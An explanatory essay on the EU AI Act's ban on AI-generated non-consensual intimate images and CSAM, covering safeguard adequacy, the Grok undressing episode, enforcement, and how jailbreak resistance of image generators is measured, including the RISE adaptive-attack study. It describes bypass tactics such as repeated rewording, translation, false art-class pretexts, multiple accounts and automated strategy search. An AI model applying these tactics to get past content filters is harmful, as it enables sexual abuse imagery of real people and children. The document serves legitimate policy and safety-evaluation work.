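Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the forbidden output, taking foreseeable misuse into account. Recital 12 lists examples, including the data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection that providers already use. It also lists usage restrictions and notice-and-action mechanisms, through which people report a picture and the provider responds. The recital introduces these measures with "could include", so a provider may leave one out if the others reliably prevent the forbidden output.

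The recital then sets conditions for the measures as a whole:

1. They are reasonable for the specific AI system.
2. They align with the state of the art.
3. They demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

The last condition must be met taking into account known and reasonably foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways to bypass the measures without significant technical modification.

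A provider has to meet all of these conditions, so matching its competitors' safeguards is not enough if those safeguards are poor. Mindgard's jailbreak, for example, worked first on ChatGPT and then on Grok. If one jailbreak defeats several leading products, each provider can say that its safeguards are as good as anyone's, but it still has to show that they reduce the likelihood sufficiently. A provider whose filters block most abuse may also fail because better filters have become standard, even if its own product has not changed.

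The word "demonstrably" also matters in practice, because a provider that has never tested its system against determined users cannot show that its filters work, even if they are excellent. The authority would presumably still have to prove a breach before imposing a fine, but a provider without test records would be in a weak position because it has better access to its own system than anyone else.

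The article's "reliably prevent" sounds stricter than the recital's "sufficiently reduce", and a victim's lawyer could argue that the article should prevail because it is the binding text. But "reliably" does not have to mean that the safeguards never fail, since people call a car reliable even though it may break down once in ten years. In recital 14, the European Union also defends the ban's effect on free expression and business partly on the ground that general systems need only "reasonable and adequate" measures. Requiring perfect safeguards would undermine that defence.

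Under recital 12, the measures should reduce the likelihood "in each specific case", but "case" is ambiguous. If it means a single request, a provider would have to show that its protection was sufficient for every photograph and every wording, which comes close to a guarantee. It could also mean a particular AI system, which would let the provider rely on its overall results. The second reading is better because the same sentence begins with what is reasonable for the specific system.

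This settles the legal position of an ordinary jailbreak fairly well. A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, so it is not a significant technical modification, and the provider cannot blame the resulting picture on someone who modified the product. (Fine-tuning that removes refusals is a much harder case.) The picture counts as evidence against the provider, especially if the method was already known or easy to guess. But it does not prove a breach, since a safeguard that sufficiently reduces the likelihood of forbidden output will still fail occasionally. The authority has to find out how much effort the jailbreak took, how often it works and what the provider did about it.

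### The duty to correct misuse

Adequate safeguards must also correct "observed or reported misuse". Because Article 5 requires safeguards that both prevent and correct, a provider can break the law by neglecting either task. For example, a company can be in breach if it has excellent filters but ignores a report of a jailbreak, or if it fixes problems quickly but launched its product with no real protection.

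"Observed" misuse includes what the provider's own staff and software notice, so the duty can apply without a complaint. For providers that keep control of their systems, for example through a website, recital 12 suggests ways to monitor and report misuse within the limits of privacy law. Without such monitoring, a company might avoid the duty by never looking for misuse. For other systems, the corrective measures must suit how the provider released the system, since the provider cannot repair a copy that a user has downloaded.

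The regulation sets no deadline for corrections and doesn't specify how thorough they must be. Blocking the exact sentence from a complaint is a very weak correction if a synonym still works. A reasonable reading is that the provider must deal with the method as far as it can identify it, then check that the obvious variants fail too. How fast it must do this presumably depends on the harm. If a method for producing CSAM is circulating on a forum, the provider needs to act within hours, even if the first remedy is crude, such as suspending image editing until engineers have a better one.

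### Applying the rule to Grok

The ban did not yet apply when users began using Grok to digitally undress people in images around New Year 2026. The episode is still the best test of the rule, because it shows how the rule would apply if the same thing happened today.

The first difficulty is working out how much of the output was forbidden. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of about 3 million pictures covers all sexualised images, not only illegal ones. Many users asked only for bikinis, and a sexualised picture of a child may or may not meet the definition in the 2011 directive. But the total is so large that a small share would be enough. If one in a thousand showed a real person's intimate parts, there were 3,000 such pictures in less than two weeks. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that users were able to generate thousands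 of nude images, including images of minors.

The pictures were foreseeable mainly because the feature let users of X edit photos that other people had posted. Any company that gave such a tool to the users of a large social network should have expected some of them to use it to undress people in photos. After the first few days, xAI no longer had to predict this, because the pictures were appearing on X. They were also reproducible, since many users got similar results from similar requests.

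Users also did not have to modify anything. "Put her in a bikini" is a plain request and hardly a jailbreak. If requests for nudity succeeded as easily, the safeguards were clearly inadequate. Köver mentions that OpenAI and Google block prompts that ask for a person to be shown naked or in a sexual act, although users can get around these blocks too. Blocking plain requests is therefore well within the state of the art. In early January, xAI would have had very little defence beyond its terms of service.

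The position from mid-January is less clear. X announced corrective measures then, and a regulator should give the company some credit for them. But the measures did not cover the separate Grok app. The app used the same technology and the company knew about the misuse, so it is hard to see why a fix that was reasonable for X was unreasonable for the app. The safeguards also look weak because Grok made a bikini picture of a reporter's colleague after the reporter had said that the colleague did not consent. That picture would probably have been lawful under point (ba), but it suggests that the system did not respond to a lack of consent, which is the fact on which the law depends.

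In the Dutch injunction case, the one video that Offlimits made on 9 March, of a real man undressing, was enough for the Amsterdam court to doubt the safeguards. Under Article 5, the new EU rule, an authority would first have to check that the video showed the man's intimate parts. It would then want to know how many attempts Offlimits had needed, whether the method worked with other photographs, and how xAI responded. The video would be strong evidence of a breach if it came from the first simple request, but weak evidence if it was the only success in hundreds of attempts.

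### If the picture appears only after fifty rewordings

Suppose instead that Grok refuses every plain request for a nude, but a user keeps rewording the request and gets a realistic nude of a colleague on the fiftieth attempt. Fifty attempts might take an hour by hand, and a simple program could make them much faster. The number of attempts is not enough to determine whether xAI has broken the law.

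One factor is whether the successful wording works again. If it works nine times out of ten, and with other people's photographs, the result is reproducible. The first user needed fifty attempts, but anyone who copies the wording from a forum needs one or two. The difficulty of finding the wording then protects nobody, and xAI must close the gap as soon as it learns of it.

If the wording fails when the user tries it again, luck probably played a large part. Suppose each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one forbidden picture in n attempts is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 64 per cent for 50 attempts and 98 per cent for 200. A user who keeps trying will almost certainly get a picture eventually, even though no single prompt produces one reliably. However, a single run is poor evidence that the rate is 2 per cent. A first success on the fiftieth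 attempt is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about one in 2,000 to one in 14. An authority would have to repeat the test many times before it could base a fine on it.

The 49 refusals also matter because they gave the provider repeated warnings that one person was trying to undress another, and recital 12 lists abuse detection among the possible safeguards. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, locking the account after five refused requests cuts the user's overall chance from 64 per cent to just under 10. The real benefit would be smaller because some users would open new accounts, and the lock would sometimes affect people whose requests were innocent. Still, a provider that lets someone try fifty times on the same photograph has left out a simple safeguard, and that omission is a better argument for a breach than the fact that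 the fiftieth wording worked.

Foreseeability also depends on how the request is reworded. Ordinary users think of translating it into French, using a slang word or claiming that the picture is for an art class, so a provider should foresee and test for these rewordings. A long sequence of invented symbols that a researcher found with special software is less foreseeable, at least until the researcher publishes it and it becomes a known method.

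On these facts, fifty rewordings alone would not justify a finding against xAI. The case against xAI would be strong if the method was reusable and xAI did not block it after a report, or if the system did not respond to repeated attempts. The case would be weak if xAI could show that the system had a low failure rate in serious tests and that it had fixed the fault quickly.

### Fines and enforcement

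A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum of €700 million.

Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the lower of the two figures applies to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), including start-ups. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000. Companies just above the SME size limit, which EU law calls small mid-caps, do not get this lower maximum under the ban. The lower maximum protects small firms that made an honest mistake, but it also protects small undressing services, whose business the legislators wanted to end. An order to withdraw the system from the market would probably hurt such a service more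 than the fine.

Who enforces the ban depends on who built the system and where people use it. Köver's description of supervision by national authorities, coordinated by the AI Office (part of the European Commission), is right for many systems. But under recitals 31 and 32, the AI Office and the Commission have exclusive powers over some of the most important systems, subject to certain exceptions.

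| System or user | Likely supervisor |
|---|---|
| A chatbot whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as the Grok app | AI Office |
| An AI system built into a very large online platform or search engine, such as Grok inside X | Commission |
| A photo editor that a small firm built on another company's model | National authority |
| An advertising agency that uses that editor | National authority |

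Germany's national authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the telecommunications regulator, which has received more than 40 new posts for its work on AI, according to Köver. The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. These gaps matter little for Grok or ChatGPT, but they could matter a good deal for the small firms that build undressing apps on other companies' models. Köver also doubts how much any authority can do about services that operate from obscure parts of the internet.

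When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system under its exclusive supervision, the office has four months to say whether it will. It can request information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. Individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Going to court matters for victims because it doesn't depend on an authority's priorities.

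When an AI system is part of a very large platform, the Commission starts with the risk assessments and audits that the platform must already produce under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. It may still open an investigation under the AI Act afterwards, but it can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If X handed over records of Grok's failures in a Digital Services Act case and did not agree to their wider use, the officials enforcing the AI ban would have to request them again under their own powers. That takes time, and the provider holds most of the evidence in such cases.

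The Commission's first step on 2 December was to use the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how undressing apps reach people through their services and what they do to prevent it. This is a sensible way to reach apps whose makers are hard to find, but it won't clarify how good a general image generator's safeguards have to be.

Köver adds that, for general generators and chatbots, the ban covers the part of the system that generates the forbidden content. Article 5 refers to the AI system as a whole, so this is better understood as a point about remedies. An authority that found the safeguards on Grok's image editing inadequate would have little reason to take the chatbot's text functions off the market too. xAI says it has disabled nudification for users in Minnesota, which suggests that a provider can restrict one function in one territory.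 An order limited to image editing would also make the ban easier to defend as proportionate.

### A standard without a pass mark

Critics can fairly object that providers face very large fines under a law that does not state what result they must achieve. OpenAI, for example, cannot tell from Article 5 whether its failure rate of about half a per cent on test prompts for sexual images is low enough. The terms "reasonable", "adequate", "reliably" and "sufficiently" all require a judgement, which officials and judges will make after the event.

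This uncertainty causes problems even if nobody is fined. A cautious provider may block medical illustrations, virtual fitting rooms and artistic nudes, all of which recital 12 leaves lawful under stated conditions. Large companies can pay lawyers and testers to develop a defensible position, while a small firm may drop image editing altogether. National authorities may also reach different conclusions about similar products. The European Union accepts in recital 15 that penalties under the ban may be criminal in nature, which strengthens the case for a rule with predictable consequences.

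A fixed number would also create problems. An attack success rate depends on the attacks used, so a model that fails on half a per cent of OpenAI's prompts could fail on 10 per cent of a set written by more skilled attackers. A provider that had to stay below a legal limit would have an incentive to use the easier set. The same rate also means different amounts of harm in different products. A failure rate of half a per cent gives five forbidden pictures a year if there are 1,000 abusive requests, and 50,000 if there are 10 million. Finally, a number that was ambitious in 2026 might be too lenient two years later, and changing an EU regulation is slow, whereas a reference to the state of the art adjusts without a new law.

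EU legislators have made the same choice before. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to protect personal data with "appropriate" technical measures, taking into account the state of the art, and sets no permissible number of breaches. This has left room for many disputes, but few people would want the law to set such a number.

For the text of Article 5, an open standard has the stronger case. Its vagueness does little harm in clear cases. Under any reading, safeguards are inadequate if a generator undresses people on request, and adequate if it resists months of expert testing and its provider promptly fixes any flaws. In the large area between these cases, the critics are right that providers need more guidance. The Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans on 2 December, the day they began to apply, and will take comments until 8 January 2027. Providers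 had to comply from the first day without a settled official interpretation, and even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

Until then, authorities can limit the unfairness through how they enforce the rules. If a provider has tested its system seriously and the dispute is about whether its failure rate is low enough, the AI Office could accept a binding commitment to improve specific safeguards by a set date. It could keep large fines for companies that did nothing to guard against plain requests for forbidden content or known jailbreaks.

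## How resistance to misuse is measured

To show that its safeguards work, as the EU ban requires, a provider has to attack its own system, or pay someone else to attack it, and record what happened. Testers can report the outcome in several ways:

| Measure | What it is | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The share of attempts that yield forbidden output, under a stated method of attack | What happens when the attacker tries again or changes method |
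| Success within n attempts | The chance that someone who tries n times gets forbidden output at least once | How long n attempts take, and whether the provider would step in |
| Universal jailbreak | Whether one method works across most forbidden requests of a kind | How hard the method was to find |
| Expert hours or money | What skilled testers spent before they found a working attack | What the attack costs the next person, who can copy it |
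| False refusal rate | The share of lawful, harmless requests that the system blocks | Whether the system stops any abuse |

A system can do well on one measure and very badly on another. For example, a system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but a false refusal rate of 100 per cent.

### Attack success rate

If testers make 1,000 attempts to get a forbidden picture and succeed 30 times, the attack success rate is 3 per cent. This rate depends as much on the test as on the system. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare it with the survival rate in a medical trial, which is hard to interpret without knowing who the patients were and how long the doctors followed them. To interpret an attack success rate, the reader needs to know what counted as success, which forbidden requests the testers used and what the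 attacker could do.

Published comparisons often mix up different quantities. In one study of a Llama 2 text model, a new jailbreak scored 89 per cent and an older one 31 per cent. The researchers generated one answer per request with the older method, but with the new one they generated 392, picked the most promising and checked whether it was forbidden. A request that works once in a hundred tries has about a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its answers set to vary a lot. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer was forbidden. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another study had scored 88 per cent on that model.

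The choice of requests can also distort the score by rewarding refusals of harmless requests. That other study used 160 requests that were meant to violate AI companies' policies, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Refusing this harmless question improved a system's score.

The success rate depends on how "attempt" is defined. Two definitions can give different but correct figures, and a provider would prefer to quote the lower one. In *RISE*, the automated search for jailbreaks, each prompt produced three pictures, and the prompt counted as a success if at least one of them was forbidden. The highest success rate was 13 per cent of prompts. If the three pictures are independent and equally likely to be forbidden, that is about 4.5 per cent of pictures.

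### Success within n attempts

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs about ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) attempts for an even chance of at least one success. That is 23 attempts if p is 3 per cent and 5 if p is 13 per cent. A 95 per cent chance requires 99 and 22 attempts respectively. A provider could truthfully advertise the 3 per cent system as blocking 97 per cent of attacks, although a patient user would probably defeat it within an hour.

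The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects the next, but real attackers learn from refusals. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1 per cent chance and gains one percentage point with each failure, because the refusals show which words to avoid. They are more likely than not to have succeeded by the twelfth attempt, compared with the 69th for an attacker who never learns.

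Account bans limit the number of attempts from each account, though Creţu and colleagues point out that attackers can open several accounts. If each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of success and the provider locks each account after five attempts, a user with one account has a 14 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and a user with five accounts has a 53 per cent chance. Evaluators who test for success within n attempts should therefore report how many attempts the provider's monitoring allows and how easily a banned user can return.

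The chance of success also varies between requests, which an average does not show. Suppose that half of all forbidden requests never work and the other half work 6 per cent of the time. The average is 3 per cent, but only 38 per cent of requests would succeed within 23 attempts, compared with 50 per cent if every request had a 3 per cent chance. When Chouldechova and colleagues made a model's answers more random, the average success rate per answer hardly changed over most settings, but success within 49 attempts rose because many requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally.

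### Universal jailbreaks and the cost of finding one

A universal jailbreak is worse than a trick that works for one picture, because anyone who learns it can reuse it for most requests of the same kind. However, testing for one gives only a yes-or-no result. If testers don't find one, it may still exist, and the result doesn't show whether they searched for an afternoon or a year.

The hours or money that testers spent help show how much effort an attack takes. Suppose that experts search for 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and that each hour gives them the same chance of success. Then the average search would take at least about 330 hours, with 95 per cent confidence. This estimate applies to outside attackers only if they are no more skilled than the testers and search by hand. In *RISE*, people only defined what counted as a violation and wrote three to five one-sentence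 descriptions of scenes. Language models did the rest, so an estimate in expert hours would make the attack seem much more expensive than it was.

Finding an attack can also cost far more than using it. *RISE* used up to 2,500 pictures per run to search for good strategies, then reused the best ones. At a success rate of 13 per cent, someone with such a strategy would need about 5 prompts, or 15 pictures, for an even chance of success. If a picture cost four cents, the search would cost up to $100 and the later use 60 cents. A provider should report both figures, because people who copy the original attacker's method do not have to repeat the search.

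Creţu and colleagues propose measuring an attack by how long it takes. The attacker needs t₁ + t₂ × Q, where t₁ is the time spent changing the model (zero for a jailbreak), t₂ is the time to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of pictures needed for a chosen chance of success. The developer sets a minimum time for the attack, for example 20 years. At ten seconds a picture, 20 years is about 63 million pictures. For an attacker to have no more than an even chance by then, p, the chance of success with each picture, would have to be about one in 90 million, and a thousand attackers working together would still reach an even chance in a week. Creţu and colleagues accept that the number of attempts can show a defence is too weak, but doubt that it can show a defence is strong enough. People who want CSAM may be willing to wait days and share the cost of computers.

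### False refusals

Lawful requests usually far outnumber abusive ones, so even a small false refusal rate can affect many people. Suppose a system receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10,000 are abusive. If it wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the lawful requests, it refuses almost 100,000 of them a day, about ten times the number of abusive requests it receives.

The rate at which a system refuses lawful requests depends heavily on which requests the testers choose. Nearly any filter will allow a picture of a mountain. A better test includes lawful requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as requests for breast cancer diagrams, swimwear catalogues and family photographs on a beach. Even then, the rate counts all refusals equally, although refusing a medical drawing may matter more than refusing a joke.

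An experiment in *RISE* illustrates why an attack success rate should be reported with a false refusal rate. The experiment used the same image model throughout and changed only the limit at which a filter blocked sexual content. An automated attacker succeeded with about one picture in eight when the limit was 0.85, and never when it was 0.05. But a filter set at 0.05 reacts to such faint signs of sexual content that it would probably block many innocent pictures as well.

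### What a clean test proves

If every attack in a test fails, the tester can put an upper limit on the success rate but cannot conclude that it is zero. If the true rate were 1 per cent, 300 independent attacks would all fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. After 300 attacks with no successes, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, the upper limit at this confidence level after n attacks with no successes is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such attacks, and showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

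The true success rate may be far below the upper bound, but the test has established only the bound. At a rate of 1 per cent, a user would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, so 300 attempts without a success can't rule out that one persistent person could defeat the system in a day.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers try 10 jailbreaks 30 times each, they get 300 results from only 10 methods. If each jailbreak either works fairly often or never works, the repetitions add little, and the test shows only that less than about 26 per cent of such methods work.

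The bound holds only for the kind of attack that the testers used. Three hundred clean trials with typed English requests provide little evidence about how the model would respond to requests in Welsh or to uploaded photographs. Creţu and colleagues explain that nobody can test every combination of prompt and random noise, or use current theory to prove that a model is secure. A provider that reports a clean test should therefore describe the attacks in enough detail for an authority to see which kinds of attack were not tested.

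### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

A fixed set of prompts is cheap to run, other people can repeat the test, and the results show whether a new version of a system is worse than the last one. But a provider can train its filters to block exactly those prompts, and published attacks go out of date as providers fix the weaknesses they exploit.

*RISE* re-ran several earlier attack methods against current commercial image generators and judged the results more strictly. Some of these methods had reported success rates of around 30 per cent or more, but in the new tests success fell to near zero. The paper also tested two systems with 2,048 prompts that another group had published. Under 1 per cent worked on one system and none on the other, so a provider that tested only with such prompts would find almost no failures.

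The researchers then used an adaptive attack that revised general strategies rather than individual prompts. Their program used each strategy to write prompts, scored the resulting pictures, and altered the strategies that did best. After this search, success rates reached as much as 13 per cent on three commercial generators. Stricter judging partly explains the fall in the older methods' scores, but not the gap between those scores and the adaptive attack's, because both were judged by the same strict standard.

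Adaptive tests are harder to compare, because the result depends on the attacker's skill and budget. If one provider's testers had 2,500 pictures to learn from and another's had 250,000, the second provider could have the better system and still get the worse score. An adaptive test is still better evidence for legal purposes, since providers must also guard against foreseeable rewordings. Fixed prompts are best for routine checks between adaptive tests.

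### Errors by automated judges

People cannot look at every picture in a test of many thousands, so testers use a program, called a judge, to decide which outputs are forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of its mistakes. If the judge catches a share h of the real violations and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless outputs, the rate it reports will on average be

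h × p + f × (1 − p)

In one worked example, two systems each fail half the time, and a judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of each system's outputs. The judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, so the measured failure rates are 60 per cent for one and 46 per cent for the other.

False alarms matter more when violations are rare. If a system has a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, and a judge catches 90 per cent of violations but wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless pictures, the reported rate is 2.4 per cent. That is almost five times too high, and more than four in five of the flagged pictures are harmless.

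Judges can also make a system look too safe. *RISE* checked judges against about 1,300 generated pictures labelled by hand. In pictures from one commercial generator, a widely used detector called NudeNet found 8 per cent of the real nudity violations. InternVL2 found 79 per cent, but only 35 per cent of the pictures it flagged were real violations. For every 100 real violations, NudeNet would report about 12 and InternVL2 about 226. The judge *RISE* chose, a Gemini model with detailed instructions, would report about 104. It missed 30 per cent of the violations, and a third of the pictures it flagged were not violations, so its total is nearly right partly because these errors offset each other.

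These errors also affect tests that find no violations. If NudeNet had checked 300 pictures and flagged none, the true failure rate could still be about 12 per cent, because it would miss nearly all violations.

An automated attacker amplifies a weak judge's errors because it searches for whatever the judge scores as a success. One earlier method succeeded on 55 of 75 prompts according to its own judge, but on only 5 of 75 according to the stricter judge. Human reviewers can correct false alarms by checking the apparent successes, but they also need to check a random sample of the apparent failures to find violations that the judge missed. Human reviewers also disagree with each other. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the *RISE* annotators was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, and between 0.24 and 0.38 for categories such as hate and self-injury.

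### When the test itself may be a crime

To test whether a system will produce non-consensual intimate material, testers can use photographs of adult volunteers who have explicitly consented to the test. The resulting pictures are outside the EU ban, but the system's task is much the same as it would be with a stranger's photograph. Testers have no equivalent method for CSAM, and a tester who gets a system to produce it may have committed a serious offence.

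Under recital 13 of the European Union's amendment, the ban on CSAM should not prevent the use of an AI system where a "without right" defence applies under national law. The phrase comes from the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which requires member states to punish certain acts committed "without right". The recital's examples include police work and the "legitimate use" of a system in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and in evaluations of whether the system complies with the ban.

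The recital gives providers only limited protection. It covers the AI Act's own ban and relies on a defence that must already exist in national law. If a member state's criminal code has no exception for private testers, a company there would be unwise to rely on one sentence in a preamble. The recital also does not define a legitimate test. Secure computers, a written plan and prompt deletion of the output would all help, but a company needs to know the conditions before it starts testing.

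Britain has chosen a system of permits. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether a model could produce prohibited material, or faced significant legal risk if they did. Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Secretary of State may make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. They may test whether someone made or adapted a technology for prohibited material, and whether people can use it to create such material. The second test matters for general-purpose models because nobody built them for abuse.

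The defence can cover offences beyond CSAM, including possessing an abuse-image generator, creating intimate images of adults and possessing extreme pornography. Regulations may attach conditions and fees to an authorisation and make it a crime to break the conditions. According to the British government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online. Section 111 took effect on 29 June 2026, but a tester has no defence under it until regulations are in force and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester.

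US federal law is the least favourable to testers. Orrick's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2024) explains that the law treats AI-generated CSAM like any other CSAM, that knowingly possessing it is a crime, and that the child depicted does not have to exist. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) goes further, stating that attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States regardless of intent or success. On that view, a tester could commit an offence even if the system refuses the request.

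That statement is probably too broad as a description of American law. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concludes that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM, though not, for example, fake pornographic images of teenage girls. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that the federal statute on obscene images of children applies only if the picture is legally obscene. Prosecutors used this statute against a man who had allegedly made pictures of fictional children with Stable Diffusion. But these exceptions are little help to testers, because nobody can know before generating a picture whether it will fall under one.

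Pfefferkorn and other Stanford researchers have therefore proposed a safe harbour, a law that would let companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The main worry about such a law is that offenders could pose as testers. Requiring authorisation in advance, as Britain does, would largely address this, but it would exclude independent researchers who find a fault without having applied for a permit. For now, an American provider that sells in Europe has to demonstrate that its safeguards work, but the most direct way to do so could expose it to prosecution at home.

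### Substitutes for a direct test

The most obvious substitute is to test the parts of CSAM separately. Testers can check how often a system breaks its rules by producing nude pictures of fictional adults, and how readily it draws children in ordinary scenes. A system that cannot do one of these things at all is unlikely to combine them. If a model can't draw people, that is strong evidence that it can't produce CSAM. But most general image generators draw clothed children without difficulty, as they should, so for those systems the evidence comes almost entirely from the nudity test.

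The two results are not enough to calculate a rate for CSAM. Suppose that jailbreaks get past a nudity filter 2 per cent of the time and past a separate filter for sexualised depictions of children 5 per cent of the time. If the filters fail independently, both fail in 0.1 per cent of attempts. But if the same trick defeats both, for instance by making the whole request look like a medical question, the figure could be as high as 2 per cent. Separate tests also miss any filter that reacts only to the combination, which may be the provider's best safeguard.

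Creţu and colleagues used images of children wearing glasses as a stand-in because a harmless combination of concepts comes closer to the real problem. This test can show whether a model still combines two concepts after a developer has tried to remove one. However, their images contained faces and clothed bodies, whereas CSAM may hide the face and depends on poses that the test did not cover. Commercial systems are not designed to refuse requests for images of a child with glasses, so the test measures a model's ability to produce the combination but not its refusals. A provider could train a copy of its filters to block another harmless combination and then attack that copy, but the result's relevance to CSAM would still depend on how similar the two tasks are.

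Evaluators can also examine a model without generating an image. Suriyakumar and colleagues developed a method for LoRAs, which are small add-on files that specialise an image model in a style, a person or a type of content. They feed random noise into the model with the LoRA attached, record its internal activity at several steps, and average the results. A classifier trained on known examples then predicts whether the LoRA was specialised for abuse. According to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, the method correctly identified every LoRA adapted for CSAM. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a simpler technique that examines the main direction of change in each layer of the LoRA without running the model.

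A perfect score on 60 files would still be consistent with an error rate of almost 5 per cent. The method of Suriyakumar and colleagues also detects only direct training on abuse material, so it can miss a user who combines two add-ons that are harmless on their own. It is best used on websites that host add-ons, and perhaps as evidence, under the British offence, that someone "adapted" a model. It can't measure how often a hosted chatbot's filters fail.

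Providers of hosted systems can also draw evidence from their own records, which contain the prompts that real abusers tried and the images that the output filter blocked. These records are more realistic than any stand-in, but they include only what the provider noticed. If reports of CSAM from a service double, its filters may have become worse at preventing it or better at detecting it.

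## What jailbreak tests show about hosted systems

A hosted system runs on its provider's computers, so an attacker has to get past every safeguard the provider has installed. Tests of hosted systems therefore give a fair idea of how much protection companies can offer today. Testers have found universal jailbreaks for some systems within minutes, while another system withstood 1,700 hours of expert attacks without failing completely. The difference comes partly from the kind of content and partly from how hard the testers tried.

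### Image generators under sustained attack

*RISE*, which the company White Circle published in September 2026, is one of the more careful public tests of commercial image generators. Its main comparison covers OpenAI's DALL·E 3, from 2023, and two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. The researchers tried to obtain pictures of naked women, which all three systems prohibit. For each system, their program searched for effective strategies over 2,500 pictures, then used the five best for another 1,500. The prompts came from a freely available language model that had already been modified to stop refusing requests.

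A prompt counted as a success if at least one of its three pictures was explicit. With the five best strategies, the results were:

| System | Success rate according to the automated judge | Success rate after human review | Prompts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% | 5 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% | 7 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 21 |

Press reports quote a range of 3 to 13 per cent, which matches the rates after human review. These rates apply to an attacker who has already finished the search. The rates during the search were lower, at 5.2 per cent for DALL·E 3, 5.7 per cent for Nano Banana 2 and 1.5 per cent for GPT-Image-2.

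The decimals make the figures look more exact than they are. Since the 1,500 pictures come from about 500 prompts, the rate for GPT-Image-2 is based on roughly 16 successful prompts. Even if the prompts were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 5 per cent, and they are not, because they share the same five strategies. The rate may also be too low, because the reviewers seem to have checked only pictures that the judge had flagged. Among the human-rated pictures from GPT-Image-2, the judge missed 29 per cent of the real violations, and correcting for this would raise the rate to about 4.6 per cent.

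White Circle, where all the authors work, also has a commercial interest in the result. As an AI security company, it gains if customers distrust the filters that come with image models. The reviewers were on the same team. However, they counted only clearly explicit pictures, and much of the paper argues that earlier, more alarming figures were too high, when a company that only wanted to frighten customers could have repeated them.

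The researchers also ran the search on a fourth service, Leonardo.ai, where 40 per cent of prompts succeeded. That is about 26 times the rate for GPT-Image-2 at the same stage. Even a large measurement error would not remove a gap of that size, so some companies are clearly far behind what others have shown to be possible.

These rates do not measure how often the systems break the EU ban. The researchers typed descriptions of scenes and did not upload photographs of real people, so most of the explicit pictures probably showed nobody identifiable. The results are still relevant because a filter that blocks nudity will stop many explicit pictures, whether or not they show an identifiable person. But a provider may check edits of uploaded photographs more or less strictly, and this test could not detect that difference.

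The test suggests that account monitoring did little. The researchers requested about 4,000 pictures from each of the three main systems, and most of their prompts were attempts to get forbidden content. According to *RISE*, the time this took depended mainly on how fast the providers' computers responded and on request limits that apply to every customer.

### Less nudity, more violence

The researchers also tested four other kinds of content. The table gives the percentage of successful prompts, with the figures for nudity repeated for comparison.

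| Content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nudity | 13.3 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| Self-injury | 0.9 | 47.0 | 11.2 |
| Graphic violence | 5.4 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| Hateful or dehumanising content | 32.9 | 21.3 | 31.0 |
| Suicide | 10.1 | 9.0 | 7.4 |

The newer models did much worse on self-injury and graphic violence, but better on nudity. The differences for suicide are small, and only Google's model did clearly better on hateful content. Between OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2, the failure rate for nudity fell by three quarters, while the rate for graphic violence more than tripled. These results therefore don't show that image generators in general have become easier to misuse.

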